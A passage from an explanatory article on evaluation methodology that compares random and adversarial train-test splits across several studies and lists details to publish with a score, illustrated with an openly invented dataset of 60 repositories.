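| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overestimated performance on all six tasks and on a seventh, estimating translation quality. This strongly supports the paper's main point.

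The case for adversarial splits is weaker. Søgaard and colleagues report a mean squared difference from the new samples of 0.030 for random splits and 0.011 for adversarial ones. Most of this gap comes from the two tasks on identifying words and detecting swaps, for which the new samples came from a different collection of books. On the other five tasks, the figures work out to about 0.005 for random splits and 0.004 for adversarial ones. Adversarial splits also underestimated performance on three of the seven tasks, and nobody could have known in advance which three.

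Gorman and Bedrick cared more about rankings than scores, and a random split could still rank systems correctly if it inflated all their scores equally. However, Søgaard and colleagues found a case where the ranking reversed. Removing one layer from their part-of-speech model lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. That is only one pair of models, but Code2Vec and Code2Seq swapped ranks in a similar way.

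Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the original proposal to cross-validation on several datasets, with a Bayesian estimate of how likely one model is to beat another. Using more datasets makes a ranking more trustworthy, but shuffling sentences within each dataset would not remove the leak between neighbouring sentences.

A later study by Liu and Dorr (2024), *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, seems to contradict Søgaard and colleagues. Liu and Dorr trained four kinds of model in 19 languages to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They set aside part of each dataset as new data, then split the rest either randomly or adversarially. The best model's F1 under the random split was 0.80, the same as its average on the new data. Under the adversarial split it was 0.76, compared with 0.79 on the new data.

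But Liu and Dorr drew those new data at random from the same dataset, so a random split was bound to predict scores on them well. When they chose the new data adversarially instead, the random split overestimated F1 by 0.15 on average, and the adversarial split by 0.09. Each kind of split best predicted scores on new data chosen in the same way. Random splits preserved rankings slightly more often, both on randomly chosen new data (91 against 90 percent) and on adversarially chosen new data (79 against 76 percent), which gives Gorman and Bedrick a little support. Liu and Dorr had no data from other sources to test on, and they don't extend their conclusion to other tasks.

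The two sides mostly answer different questions. Repeated random splits show whether a ranking would hold on another draw from the same pool, and new samples show whether it would hold on a different source or date. An evaluator can test both by repeating the split with different seeds while keeping each article or repository entirely in one part of the split. This is also more useful than making the test as hard as possible, because a score on the strangest tenth of the data doesn't predict performance for any particular user. By 2026, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, had concluded that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that no single answer is right.

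### What to publish with a score

Dhar and colleagues also found that the author checklists for two groups of major conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, ask for details of the train-test split. Percentages such as "80/10/10" don't give readers enough detail to judge the result. The entries below describe the invented dataset of 60 repositories.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Fixing future bugs in projects the model has not trained on |
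| Grouping unit | Repository, with forks and copies merged |
| Timestamp | Merge date from the hosting site |
| Split date | 1 January 2026, with no gap |
| Duplicate threshold | Jaccard similarity of 0.7 on runs of five tokens |
| Group counts | 48 repositories in training, 12 held out, 200 examples in each |
| Training cutoff | September 2025 for the base model |
| Identifiers | A public file with every example's commit and its side of the split |
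| Scores | 60% on new code in known repositories, 50% on old code in held-out ones, 48% on new code in held-out ones |

These entries let readers find problems. For example, most of the old code predates the base model's cutoff, so the model's pretraining data may include the answers to the tasks behind the 50 percent score. The 48 percent score is less likely to be affected, but it comes from only 12 repositories.

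The file of identifiers is the most useful entry because other people can use it to repeat the overlap counts, try a stricter duplicate threshold, or compare the test set with their own training data. If the test set must stay secret, its holder can run these comparisons for others and publish the counts.

Volodkevich and colleagues add that authors should state which data the model receives as input during the test, which answers they hold out, and what they exclude from both. For a system with retrieval, the input includes everything in the index, so the description should also give the index's date.
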